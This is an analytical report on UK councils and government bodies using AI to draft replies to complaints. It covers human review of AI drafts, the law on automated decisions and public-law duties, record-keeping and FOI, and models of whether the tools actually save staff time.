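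Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor changes. The assessors thought this made errors more likely to get through, but believed that the ministry's "robust human review step" kept the risk low. This is not very reassuring, because staff were accepting drafts almost unchanged at that step, though some drafts may have needed few changes. Pennington gives no count of the errors that staff missed, and seven people are too few for a reliable rate.

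The doctors who edited nearly every draft seem more careful, but they may still have missed the mistakes. An officer can shorten a letter, soften its tone and correct a date while leaving a wrong conclusion unchanged.

Suppose the officer in the parking case asks for a draft before looking into the complaint. The AI writes, "We have investigated and found that a second payment machine was working, so the fine was correct," although the officer has not yet investigated. The officer then checks the log, confirms that the second machine was working, and sends the letter. The officer has checked only the point the draft raised, and has not considered the stairs, the father's dementia or the call to report the fault.

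Errors in the complaint can also pass into the reply. The solicitors in Local Government Lawyer warn that an AI-assisted response to an AI-assisted complaint risks "compounding errors". For example, the draft might state that the council has considered *Tallis v Westbridge Council* and does not think the ruling applies. The driver would then have a letter in which the council treats an invented case as real.

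The Department for Education and the CPS both rely on staff to catch hallucinations, but their public records give no figure for how many errors staff miss. A public body could measure this by planting mistakes, such as a wrong date, a nonexistent policy or a missing point, in a sample of drafts and counting how many of them officers catch. A manager would then remove the rest. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if officers caught 21 of 30 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

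A second reviewer may read a letter less closely because a colleague has already approved it, and the two are then likely to miss the same errors. More errors would then get through than the 9% expected if two people each missed 30% independently. The CPS has several layers of review, so it would need to test those layers together.

### Recording the findings first

Officers can avoid much of this problem by writing down their findings before they ask for a draft. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman already expects the person who responds to a complaint to keep an open mind and consider all the relevant evidence carefully. In the parking case, the record could be as short as this:

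| Point | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Machine by the lift | Fault log | Broken on 3 September |
| Second machine | Fault log and the driver's account | Working, but the driver could not leave their father to reach it |
| Report of the fault | Call record | Driver rang 15 minutes before the warden issued the fine |
| Challenge to the fine | Parking records | Council failed to reply for seven weeks |

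The officer would add the decision and the remedy, then tell the AI to write only from this record. This would also make the draft easier to check, because the officer could compare it with the record row by row to find anything the AI had added or left out.

The drawback is that the officer has to do most of the thinking before the AI saves any time. The findings on a missed bin may fit in two lines, but those on a long dispute about care could take most of a day to write. An officer in a hurry could also ask a chatbot to fill in the findings, which would defeat the purpose.

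In the New Zealand trial, the check came after the draft, and the two orders were not compared in that trial or with the UK tools. The case for recording findings before drafting therefore rests on reasoning rather than measured results. A council could test it by giving two groups of officers the same past complaints, with one group starting from an AI draft and the other from the evidence, and comparing their decisions.

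The New Zealand assessors proposed a different safeguard, based on staff experience. New staff would work without AI for six months, then use it on increasingly complex letters, and would have to consult a subject expert before using it on the hardest. This would give them time to learn what a correct answer looks like. The assessors also recommended moving towards AI agents that sort letters, find the relevant policy and write the first draft. The ministry told Pennington that these recommendations were not its own, but that it was already testing agents on ministerial letters.

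The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman leaves decisions after triage to human caseworkers but allows AI to give them summaries, evidence and recommendations. A recommendation can influence a caseworker in the same way as a finished draft. The Ombudsman could reduce this influence by showing the recommendation only after the caseworker has recorded a view.

In guidance announced on 7 October 2026, New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, said that AI could help prepare a "first cut" of a response to a request for official information, especially by finding relevant material and suggesting what to black out. He called the human element "vital", according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026). His approval only partly applies to complaints, because an officer can check a suggested redaction against the document, whereas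 a finding that the council treated someone unfairly requires a judgement about what happened.

### How people react to AI-written replies

People tend to think less of writing when they believe a machine produced it, as the Princeton experiment with swapped authorship labels showed. None of the texts were apologies from public bodies, which might provoke a stronger reaction because an apology's value depends partly on somebody meaning it. Property118 reported that Richard Blakeway, the Housing Ombudsman, called an apology "a human way to acknowledge the pain organisational failings can cause".

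Readers can prefer unlabelled AI replies to human ones. Kaur and colleagues showed healthcare workers ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors (the experiment also appears in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). The workers rated the AI replies higher for empathy and readability, but their ratings for accuracy and relevance did not differ significantly. They recognised the AI replies 73% of the time and the doctors' replies 50% of the time. Patients might have reacted differently.

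If residents are no better at recognising human writing, officers who write every word themselves may still be suspected of using AI. Crichton plays on this suspicion in *Complaints in the age of AI* by asking readers when they began to wonder whether AI had written its opening paragraph. Specific details are a better defence than a warmer tone. A letter that mentions the driver's call at 2.05pm shows that a person or a system checked the records. In both housing cases, the Ombudsman ordered the landlord to apologise verbally, in person or by phone, which a drafting tool cannot do for an officer.

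## Deciding the case and answering for it

Every reply to a complaint involves recommending an outcome, making the decision and signing the letter. For a simple complaint, one case officer may do all three. When AI drafts the letter, it often supplies the recommendation too, and the resident cannot tell from the signature whether anyone actually made the decision.

### Recommending, deciding and signing

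In the parking case, suppose an AI tool suggests upholding the fine because the second machine was working. The case officer reads the file, sees that the driver could not leave their father, and cancels the fine. The head of parking signs the letter, but the officer made the decision. If the officer had clicked "approve" without opening the file, the head of parking would still have signed the letter, but nobody would have considered the case.

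The council is legally responsible either way. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, that a public authority remains responsible for a decision when AI assists the official who takes it. Buying the tool from a company does not change this. *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that data protection duties fall on the organisation that uses an AI output to decide something about a person, whoever built the system. A council might recover money from its supplier under the contract, but it still has to answer to the driver.

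Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to spot the risks.

Signing a letter that someone else drafted is acceptable. Chief executives and ministers do it every day, and the courts accept that civil servants take most decisions in a minister's name. But a junior official who drafts a letter has normally read the file, whereas with an AI draft it is possible that nobody has.

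### When the rules on automated decisions apply

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They appear as Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Their safeguards cover decisions that use personal data and meet two conditions:

- The decision is significant, meaning that it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one.
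- The decision is based solely on automated processing, meaning that there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

An organisation that takes such decisions must give people information about them and let those people put their side, get human intervention and contest the result.

A stricter rule covers significant decisions that rely even partly on special category data, which includes health information. An organisation can fully automate such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The driver's letter mentions a father with dementia, so a fully automated decision on the fine that took this into account would probably fall under the stricter rule, as would many such decisions on adult social care complaints.

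Articles 22A to 22D do not mention complaints. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives examples of significant decisions that include issuing a fine and refusing a public service. It also lists effects to consider, such as those on a person's finances, health or housing. Applied to complaints, they suggest the following:

| Decision | Significant? | Reason |
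|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a complaint | No | It settles nothing |
| Apologising for a late reply | Usually not | The person's rights and circumstances stay the same |
| Upholding a fine | Yes | The person has to pay |
| Refusing to restore a home care visit | Yes | It affects health and access to an essential service |
| Refusing compensation | Depends | The amount and the person's finances both matter |
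| Closing a complaint during triage | Unclear | It may end the person's chance of an investigation |

The last row matters for the PHSO, whose policy allows automated decisions during triage. If closing a complaint counts as a significant decision, the safeguards apply to every closure that lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all similar decisions unless they can confidently identify who will be seriously affected. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* interprets the ICO's new examples as bringing a broader set of decisions within the rules.

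The ICO's consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. It planned to publish the final text that summer, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter do not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has chosen automated decisions by public bodies as one of ten new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer.

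### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under the ICO's draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the information on which the decision was based.

The person has to do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI (London councils' technology body) and the law firm Shoosmiths, likewise calls for human review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

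Organisations can easily believe they meet this standard when they do not. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, when the regulator looked at automated recruitment, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager chose who went through to the next stage. The evidence indicated that in practice the tools were often making the decisions.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can see every applicant's answers and has been trained to review them all, but looks closely at the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager makes the final click.

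Complaint handling could divide in the same way. Officers will probably check a draft that offers £500 carefully, because someone has to authorise the payment. Rejecting a complaint costs the council nothing on the day, so an officer in a hurry may send that draft without a careful check. Residents whose complaints are rejected would then be the least likely to get a human review, although they have the most reason to want one.

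### Sixty drafts a day

Suppose an officer approves 60 AI drafts a day and spends 40 seconds on each, or 40 minutes in total. At 250 words a minute, the officer can read about 170 words per case, fewer than many replies contain. Reading a single twenty-page complaint, at 500 words a page, would take the whole 40 minutes.

Few councils receive enough formal complaints for an officer to handle 60 a day for long. At that rate, one officer would finish Wiltshire's 783 complaints for 2025-26 in 13 working days. But a large department could reach this pace, and so could a council that handled service requests in the same way.

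One can reasonably argue that the officer's involvement is meaningful. The Act sets no minimum time, and an experienced officer may need only a few seconds to see that a reply about a missed bin is right. An officer may also change few drafts because the tool is good. Most importantly, the Act concerns the taking of the decision, which may have happened earlier. If the officer has already investigated each case and recorded a finding, the 40 seconds are spent only on checking that the letter matches it.

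The time one person has to investigate limits this last argument. In a seven-hour day, 40 minutes of approvals would leave just over six minutes to investigate each of the 60 cases. That may be enough for the missed bin, where a log shows whether the lorry came, but not for the parking complaint. The argument works better if colleagues have investigated the cases and a manager spends the 40 seconds signing each one off.

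If nobody has investigated, the officer looks much like the recruitment manager who glanced at the red applicants. The officer has the authority to change the outcome but has not had time to read or consider the information behind it.

The wording of the Act supports this view. It treats a decision by the intelligence services as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. For everyone else, it requires meaningful human involvement in taking the decision. A council officer with an "approve" button and no time to use it properly has such an opportunity, but that should not count as meaningful involvement.

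Averages can also hide how little time most cases get. If the officer spends five minutes on each of six difficult cases, ten minutes remain for the other 54, or about 11 seconds each. The council could truthfully report that its staff examine difficult cases in detail, but under the ICO's draft that would not help the other 54 people.

Forty seconds is probably not meaningful involvement if it is all the human attention a case receives, but it may well be if a proper investigation came first. A council could check which applies by tracking how often officers open the original complaint and how often they change the outcome rather than just the wording. An officer at this pace approves about 1,200 drafts a month. If the officer changed none of the outcomes, the council would need a convincing explanation, because researchers have found omissions and errors in AI summaries and drafts.

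Failing the test does not in itself make the approvals unlawful. If the reply only apologises for a delay, the automated decision rules probably do not apply. If it upholds a fine without relying on health information, the council must provide the safeguards. The council might offer the stage 2 review as the required human intervention, but it would have to tell the driver about the automated decision, and the reviewer would have to do more than approve another draft.

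Huq notes that the specific safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI substantially influenced the result. General data protection duties still apply, but the resident loses the specific right to information about an automated decision.

### Duties under public law

Public law governs how public bodies use their powers, whether or not a decision counts as automated. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) explained that courts reviewing a decision ask whether the body followed a fair procedure, stayed within its powers, took account of the relevant considerations and no others, and reached a result that a reasonable body could have reached. They do not normally ask whether the decision was right.

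**Considering the case.** A public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know. The leading authority is the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which the education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted it could select grammar school pupils in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, thought the education secretary had not informed himself adequately.

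As Huq explains, courts mostly let the public body decide how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. An officer who skipped one document would rarely breach the duty to inquire, but an officer who upheld the driver's fine from a summary that left out the father and the stairs would be more likely to, because those facts were central to the case.

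Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the body should also inquire whether the tool is suitable and reliable. The legal scholar Paul Craig goes further and suggests that courts might need to review some AI-assisted decisions more closely than the usual standard allows. Huq thinks the existing standard is flexible enough, because a tool's reliability becomes essential information once officials depend on it. On either view, a council that had never tested its summarising tool would be in a weak position. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* adds that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key data inputs came from or how good they are.

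**Giving reasons.** Lord Sales said that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but that legislation can impose one and fairness sometimes requires it. Complaints procedures usually call for reasons anyway. He added that courts strongly resist justifications that a body produces after the event. Such justifications are a particular danger with language models, which can write a fluent explanation for any outcome. If an officer approves a rejection on instinct and asks a chatbot to explain it, the reasons in the letter will not be the officer's own.

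A public body must exercise its powers itself or delegate them only as the law allows. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets councils in England and Wales delegate functions to committees, officers and other councils. The section does not mention software, so a council that let a tool decide complaints would need some other legal basis. It could argue that the officer still decides and the tool only helps, but the strength of that argument depends on how well the officer reviews the tool's work.

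A body must also keep an open mind about exceptions, which lawyers call not fettering its discretion. Suppose a council uses a standard prompt that instructs the tool to refuse every request for the early-payment rate after 14 days. The driver, who missed the deadline because the council did not reply, would then get a refusal unless an officer noticed the exception. The solicitors in Local Government Lawyer conclude that decisions must remain "clearly attributable to, and defensible by, human decision-makers".

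### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The ICO enforces the rules on automated decisions across the UK, so a Scottish health board and an English council face the same test of meaningful human involvement.

Other parts of the law differ across the UK. Scotland has its own courts and judicial review procedure, although the main grounds are similar. Section 101 does not apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland, which have their own legislation on how councils delegate. The Equality Act 2010 covers Great Britain but mostly not Northern Ireland, so a Belfast driver's argument about a disabled passenger would rest on different legislation. Each nation also has its own ombudsman and complaints standards. A Welsh or Scottish resident who wants to argue that a reply failed to give reasons should look to those standards rather than the code for English councils.

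### What to keep for a later review

A stage 2 reviewer or ombudsman can judge an AI-assisted decision only if the body has kept enough to reconstruct it. The new articles do not list the records that a body must hold, and the ICO's draft asks only for a record of how a person was involved. In practice, a reviewer would need six things:

| Record | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original complaint | Whether the council missed a point, such as the seven weeks without a reply |
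| AI summary | Whether the point had already disappeared before the officer began |
| Prompt | What the officer asked for, and which documents the tool received |
| First draft | Which findings and reasons came from the tool |
| Edits | Whether the officer changed the outcome or only the wording |
| Officer's reasons | Why the officer decided as they did, and whether they wrote this before seeing the draft |

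The times of these records matter as much as their contents. A finding saved at 10.15 and a draft created at 10.40 suggest that the officer decided first. If the officer opened the draft at 10.15 and approved it 40 seconds later, with no earlier finding on file, the council would struggle to show that anyone considered the case. The council should also record which model and version produced the text, because the supplier may replace the model before the review.

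These records can protect staff too. An officer who rejected a bad recommendation could prove it, and an officer with a target of 60 approvals a day could show that the target left no time for a proper check.

Many chatbots delete old conversations automatically. If a council set its tool to delete them after 30 days, the prompt and first draft from stage 1 could be gone before the end of the eight weeks that an English council normally has for both stages. But prompts often contain copies of the complaint, including health details about relatives, so a council that keeps this material has to secure it and delete it when it no longer needs it.

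A court would not usually see these records. Lord Sales explained that judges in judicial review rarely order a public body to disclose its documents. They rely instead on its duty of candour, which requires a full explanation of the relevant facts. A council that has not kept the prompt or the draft may be unable to give that explanation.

### Requests for prompts and AI outputs

The ICO confirms that FOI law covers staff prompts and the AI's output if staff used the AI for work and the public body still holds the information. If the tool stores past conversations, the body must search it when a request covers them. The ICO also tells bodies to move official information from the tool into their own records system and decide how long to keep it.

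A council cannot refuse a request for information because the information is inaccurate. If a summary of complaints contains a hallucination and no exemption applies, the council must release it and should explain that it doubts the content.

FOI is most useful for general material, such as the standard prompt a council uses to summarise complaints. A resident could learn from it whether the council tells its tool to look for signs of risk or to keep summaries under 100 words. A resident who wants the prompts and drafts from their own case is mostly asking for their own personal data and should make a subject access request instead. The council would have to consider removing information about other people from the reply.

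The ICO's statement covers bodies under the UK Freedom of Information Act, which the ICO enforces in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scottish public bodies come under a separate Act, enforced by the Scottish Information Commissioner. That Act also covers information recorded in any form, so the same result is likely in Scotland.

### The public register of algorithms

Residents can request prompts only if they know or suspect that a body uses AI. The government's register of algorithmic tools should help, since its records describe what each tool does, which data it uses and how people oversee it. But only central government departments have to publish records, and few councils have done so.

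It is hard to tell from the register alone how well departments comply. A missing record could mean that a department has no such tool, the tool falls outside the standard, or the department has failed to publish. A published record may also omit what complainants most need to know, such as how often staff miss a drafting tool's mistakes.

Lewisham shows the gap for councils. Stein reported on 3 December 2026 that the council had given staff Copilot and was running several other AI projects without a published AI policy or scrutiny by councillors. Lewisham could do this without breaching the standard. Residents would have to ask whether AI had helped write a reply.

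### Rulings on AI-assisted replies

No one appears to have reported an ombudsman decision criticising a UK public body for an AI-assisted reply as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that such replies are sound, because the English local government ombudsman alone decides about 22,000 complaints a year, and a passing criticism of AI in one of them could easily go unnoticed. The ICO and the information tribunal also publish many decisions that the press never covers.

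Ombudsmen may also have little reason to mention AI. If a council's reply leaves out the seven weeks of silence, the fault is the same whether an officer or a language model wrote it. The complainant may not know that AI was involved, and the ombudsman may not ask.

The best-known cases concern AI used by people dealing with a public body, or by their lawyers, rather than by the body itself. In the ICO decision that Rosenbaum described, the person making the request had apparently relied on AI. The solicitors in Local Government Lawyer cite *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court case in which the lawyers for a man suing the council had cited rulings that did not exist. The solicitors attribute the false citations to AI. The judgment's warning about unchecked citations would apply equally to a council's lawyers, but the case did not concern a reply to a complaint.

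The closest criticism of a public body comes from a legal opinion, which is not binding. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, examines two Home Office tools, one of which summarises asylum interviews. It finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate, and criticises weak safeguards against inaccurate information entering the decision process. A complainant could raise the same objections to a council that summarises complaints with an untested tool. However, a mistaken asylum decision can do far more harm than most complaint replies, so a court might expect more care in asylum cases.

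## Working out whether AI saves staff time

An AI tool can shorten some parts of a case officer's work while leaving others unchanged. The net saving depends on how long each part takes and on whether the replies prompt more letters. UK councils do not appear to have published timings for complaints handled with and without AI, but a simple model shows what they would need to measure.

### A model of one complaint

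The time a complaint takes is the total time spent reading the letter, checking its citations, investigating, and drafting the reply. All the inputs here are illustrative. The reading times without AI assume two minutes a page, based on 500 words a page and 250 words a minute.

| Minutes spent on | Two pages, no AI | Twenty pages, no AI | Twenty pages, AI summary and draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | 40 | 15 |
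| Checking citations | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Investigating | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Drafting | 45 | 45 | 20 |
| Total | 169 | 235 | 185 |

In this chart, each letter stands for about five minutes of reading (R), checking citations (C), investigating (I) or drafting (D):

```
 2 pages, no AI    RIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIDDDDDDDDD               169
20 pages, no AI    RRRRRRRRCCCCCCIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIDDDDDDDDD  235
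20 pages, with AI  RRRCCCCCCIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIIDDDD            185
```

The longer letter adds 66 minutes of staff time, and using AI saves 50. Only 25 of those minutes are saved because the letter is longer. The other 25 come from faster drafting and would also be saved on a two-page complaint.

The investigation takes 120 minutes in every case because staff still have to find the fault log and question the warden, even when AI writes a summary or a draft. The model may also understate how much work a long letter creates. If the extra points in the letter took another hour to investigate, AI would save 50 of the 126 added minutes.

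A 27% rise in complaints would use up the time AI saves, because a council can handle 127 twenty-page complaints with AI in the roughly 392 hours that 100 take without it. Complaints to the English local government ombudsman rose by a third in 2025-26. A council whose own caseload grew that fast would spend more hours than before, even with the tool, but still fewer than without it, unless the tool had caused the extra complaints.

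Follow-up letters are different because a council's own replies can provoke them. If each takes an hour to answer, an average of 0.83 extra letters per complaint cancels out the 50 minutes saved.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing the inputs shows how fragile the saving is.

| Assumption | Minutes AI saves per complaint | Rise in volume that cancels it | Extra one-hour letters that cancel it |
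|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 27% | 0.83 |
| Officer still spends 40 minutes reading | 25 | 12% | 0.42 |
| Officer still spends 45 minutes drafting | 25 | 12% | 0.42 |
| Investigation takes one hour | 50 | 40% | 0.83 |
| Investigation takes four hours | 50 | 16% | 0.83 |
| AI also cuts the two-hour investigation by a quarter | 80 | 52% | 1.33 |

Half the saving depends on the officer trusting the summary. An officer who reads all twenty pages to look for omissions loses those 25 minutes. Doing that and also rewriting the draft is the safest way to use the tool, but it saves no time.

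Investigation matters most because it takes up half of the time. Cutting it by a quarter saves 30 minutes, which is more than the summary or the draft saves. A tool that found the right records quickly could save that time while the officer still checked the facts. But an officer who accepts a draft without checking the facts also finishes sooner, and a council that recorded only time per case could not tell which had happened.

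Checking citations is the easiest work to cut without AI. If none of the legal claims could affect the outcome, the officer can skip the checks and save 30 minutes.

The time saved at a single council is modest. If a fifth of Wiltshire's 783 complaints in 2025-26 had been twenty pages long and the rest two, saving 50 minutes on each long complaint and 25 on each short one would have freed about 390 hours over the year, or roughly a quarter of one full-time post.

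### What government trials have measured

Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, give figures to compare with the model. All three trials began in autumn 2024. The largest, run by the Government Digital Service, included staff from the two departments studied in the other trials, so the three sets of results are not fully independent.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave licences to 20,000 government employees and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey of 7,115 users, not from timing their work. Users chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the evaluators took the middle of each range except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes.

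Two months later, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) found time savings on most tasks but no robust evidence that they had improved productivity. The department collected little data on whether the savings had led to more or better work, because productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation.

The department also counted time that Copilot wasted. It asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and the analysis used 300 of the diaries. The evaluators counted time as a loss if someone did not use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on editing a document from 1.7 hours to 0.4 hours.

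The evaluators then watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. These are the only observed times in the three evaluations:

| Task | Average saving in the diaries | Average saving when observed | Quality out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Summarising research (diaries) or reports (observed) | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4 and 3 |
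| Analysing data | 36 minutes | None (4 minutes slower) | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making presentations | None | 8 minutes | 1 and 2 |

With so few people, one slow typist could change an average, and the observed tasks were not the same as those in the diaries. Still, the gap for emails is a good reason to distrust estimates from memory. The summarising result looks closer to the model's assumed saving of 25 minutes on reading. But the people without Copilot had to write a summary as well as read the report, and a case officer may never have written one.

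Some of the time saved may come from staff spending less time on checking. Staff told the Department for Business and Trade that checking took less time with Copilot for about half of the emails in the diaries.

The newest of the three is the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This appears to be an average per task, because the savings on writing emails (25 minutes) and searching for information (26 minutes) were larger.

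The trial's use of a comparison group is an improvement, but both groups still estimated their own times. The licences went to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured how long the work took before the trial. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres.

These results suggest that the model overestimates the time saved. An officer who works seven hours a day and spends 235 minutes on each complaint handles about 1.8 complaints a day, so saving 50 minutes on each would save 89 minutes a day. That is more than three times the Government Digital Service's average of 26 minutes, although its survey could not record savings above 60 minutes. Saving 26 minutes a day would mean saving about 15 minutes per complaint, which a 7% rise in the number of complaints would cancel out.

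Case officers might save more time than the average civil servant because they read and write more, or less because a complaint needs more judgement than a routine email. A human resources employee in the cross-government trial described "significant concern" about Copilot's accuracy in grievance handling, which is the closest any of the three evaluations comes to complaints. The trials tested the versions of Copilot available in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models summarise and draft better, but an officer still takes just as long to read twenty pages.

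Governments elsewhere have also turned to AI without publishing much about the results. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, a government introduced AI tools explicitly in response to the surge, usually for one step of the process. The study did not measure whether the tools helped.

### Replies that lead to rebuttals

Suppose the council in the parking case sends the driver an AI-drafted rejection within two days. The driver pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a response. The chatbot writes eight pages, listing the points the council did not answer and adding a new legal argument. The officer uses the council's AI tool to summarise them and draft another reply, which the driver can paste into the chatbot again. Each round takes the driver a few minutes but may take the officer an hour, because the officer has to check whether the rebuttal contains anything new.

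In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain why such exchanges could grow. They argue that public administration has long relied on the effort of writing to keep the number of submissions within what staff can read. AI removes much of that effort, but staff attention stays limited. They call the result "congested bureaucracy".

The paper compares this to a congestion game, in which people share a limited resource and each person's use slows it down for the others. A resident gains by sending another letter if it might attract attention. If ten residents each send a rebuttal that takes an hour to answer, the officer spends ten hours replying and all ten residents wait longer. This can happen even when everyone behaves reasonably, and it doesn't require AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many records requests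 that places such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from election work.

The theory is mainly about new submissions, and the paper does not measure exchanges between chatbots. Applying the theory to rebuttals means assuming that residents expect another letter to help them, which seems plausible, particularly when the reply has missed a point.

The ICO and the Scottish Information Commissioner have both reported that people use AI to challenge replies, but their accounts do not show whether AI had drafted those replies.

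Impersonal replies may also provoke complaints. Drawing on 18 months of work in an MP's office, Davey (2026) writes in *The Slop Gap* that constituents often complained about generic replies, even when they had sent a copied campaign email themselves. This is one person's account, and it concerns bulk replies rather than AI drafts.

No one appears to have shown that AI-drafted replies draw more rebuttals than replies written by people, or to have documented a long exchange in which both sides used AI, so those parts of the loop are conjecture. A clear AI-assisted reply that answers every point might instead prevent a second letter.

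The loop would also have to be quite strong to cancel the saving in the original model. Suppose one reply in five now draws another letter, including replies to follow-up letters. That averages 0.25 follow-up letters per complaint. Cancelling the saving would take another 0.83 per complaint, so the share of replies that draw a letter would have to rise from 20% to 52%. If AI saved only 15 minutes per complaint, however, a rise to about 33% would be enough.

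The two-stage complaints procedure also limits the number of rounds at English councils. An MP's office has no such limit, so an exchange there could go on longer.

A council could test for the loop directly by assigning complaints at random to officers working with or without AI drafts, then counting the follow-up letters and stage 2 requests over the next few months. It would need about 300 complaints in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in stage 2 requests from 20% to 30%. A council of Wiltshire's size receives enough complaints in a year, and could also time the officers' work in the same trial.

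### Work that moves to later stages

AI can save a complaints team time while saving the public sector as a whole much less. A poor reply may close the case at stage 1 but lead to a stage 2 review and then to the ombudsman, whose questions the council has to answer.

Imagine that a council uses AI on 1,000 twenty-page complaints, and that weaker replies lead 100 more people to ask for stage 2. Thirty of them then go to the ombudsman. With illustrative times for each step, the hours would be:

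| Where the time goes | Hours |
|---|---|
| Saved at stage 1 (50 minutes on each of 1,000 complaints) | 833 |
| Added at stage 2 (four hours on each of 100 reviews) | 400 |
| Added at the council by the ombudsman's questions (three hours on each of 30 cases) | 90 |
| Added at the ombudsman (five hours on each of 30 cases) | 150 |
| Left over | 193 |

The stage 1 team would report a saving of 833 hours, more than four times the true figure. If about 130 people asked for a review instead of 100, and the same proportion went to the ombudsman, there would be no overall saving. The extra reviews would arrive weeks or months after the savings, so a three-month pilot could miss most of those reviews.

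There is pressure at the later stages, including sharp rises in Scottish FOI appeals and in complaints to the English ombudsman, but the figures do not show that AI replies caused it. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In each example, people may have found it easier to take their case further, whoever wrote the first decision.

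Work can also move from an MP's office to a government department. In *Department for Work and Pensions*, a written parliamentary answer from February, the minister Andrew Western (2026) said that more enquiries from MPs and more complex cases had contributed to the department's late replies. He added that it had put more staff into its complaints and correspondence teams. Western gives no cause for these increases in the available part of the answer, and AI is only one possibility.

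*The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that MPs and peers sent 181,927 letters across government in 2025, down 12% from 206,515 in 2023. If MPs' offices were passing on most of their extra email, this figure should have grown. Their staff may be handling much of it themselves, or much of it may be campaign email that needs a reply but no letter to a minister.

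### Effects on staff

The clearest evidence of strain comes from MPs' offices. PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* reports that 50.9% of the 627 respondents to this year's survey by the MPs' staff Wellness Working Group were in psychological distress because of their work. This is the highest share the survey has recorded, including during the pandemic. Davey adds that staff estimated their email had doubled in a year, and that 64% were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half.

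The union evidence is thinner than the survey, which did not come from a union, and consists mainly of the GMB's statement about rising caseloads. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* reports that Hollie Wickens, the MP's caseworker quoted in the November coverage, also said AI-related correspondence adds time to her team's work. None of these accounts gives minutes per case.

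These surveys also cannot separate AI from other causes of stress. People in distress may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and caseworkers deal with upsetting cases whether or not the letters are written with AI. *Casework Crisis* (Lilly, 2026) had already described in February how growing casework keeps MPs from their other duties.

High staff turnover makes extra work harder to manage. *You know you're not protected* (Simpson, 2026) reports that MPs' offices lose staff at twice the national average. New caseworkers take longer to investigate and are less likely to notice when a summary omits something. The times in the model would therefore be worse for an office with high turnover.

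Councils have less evidence of this kind. Worthy told MPs in *Written Evidence submitted Ben Worthy, Birkbeck College, University of London (WRP 25)* that AI-assisted FOI requests are still relatively few but put more strain on a system already under pressure.

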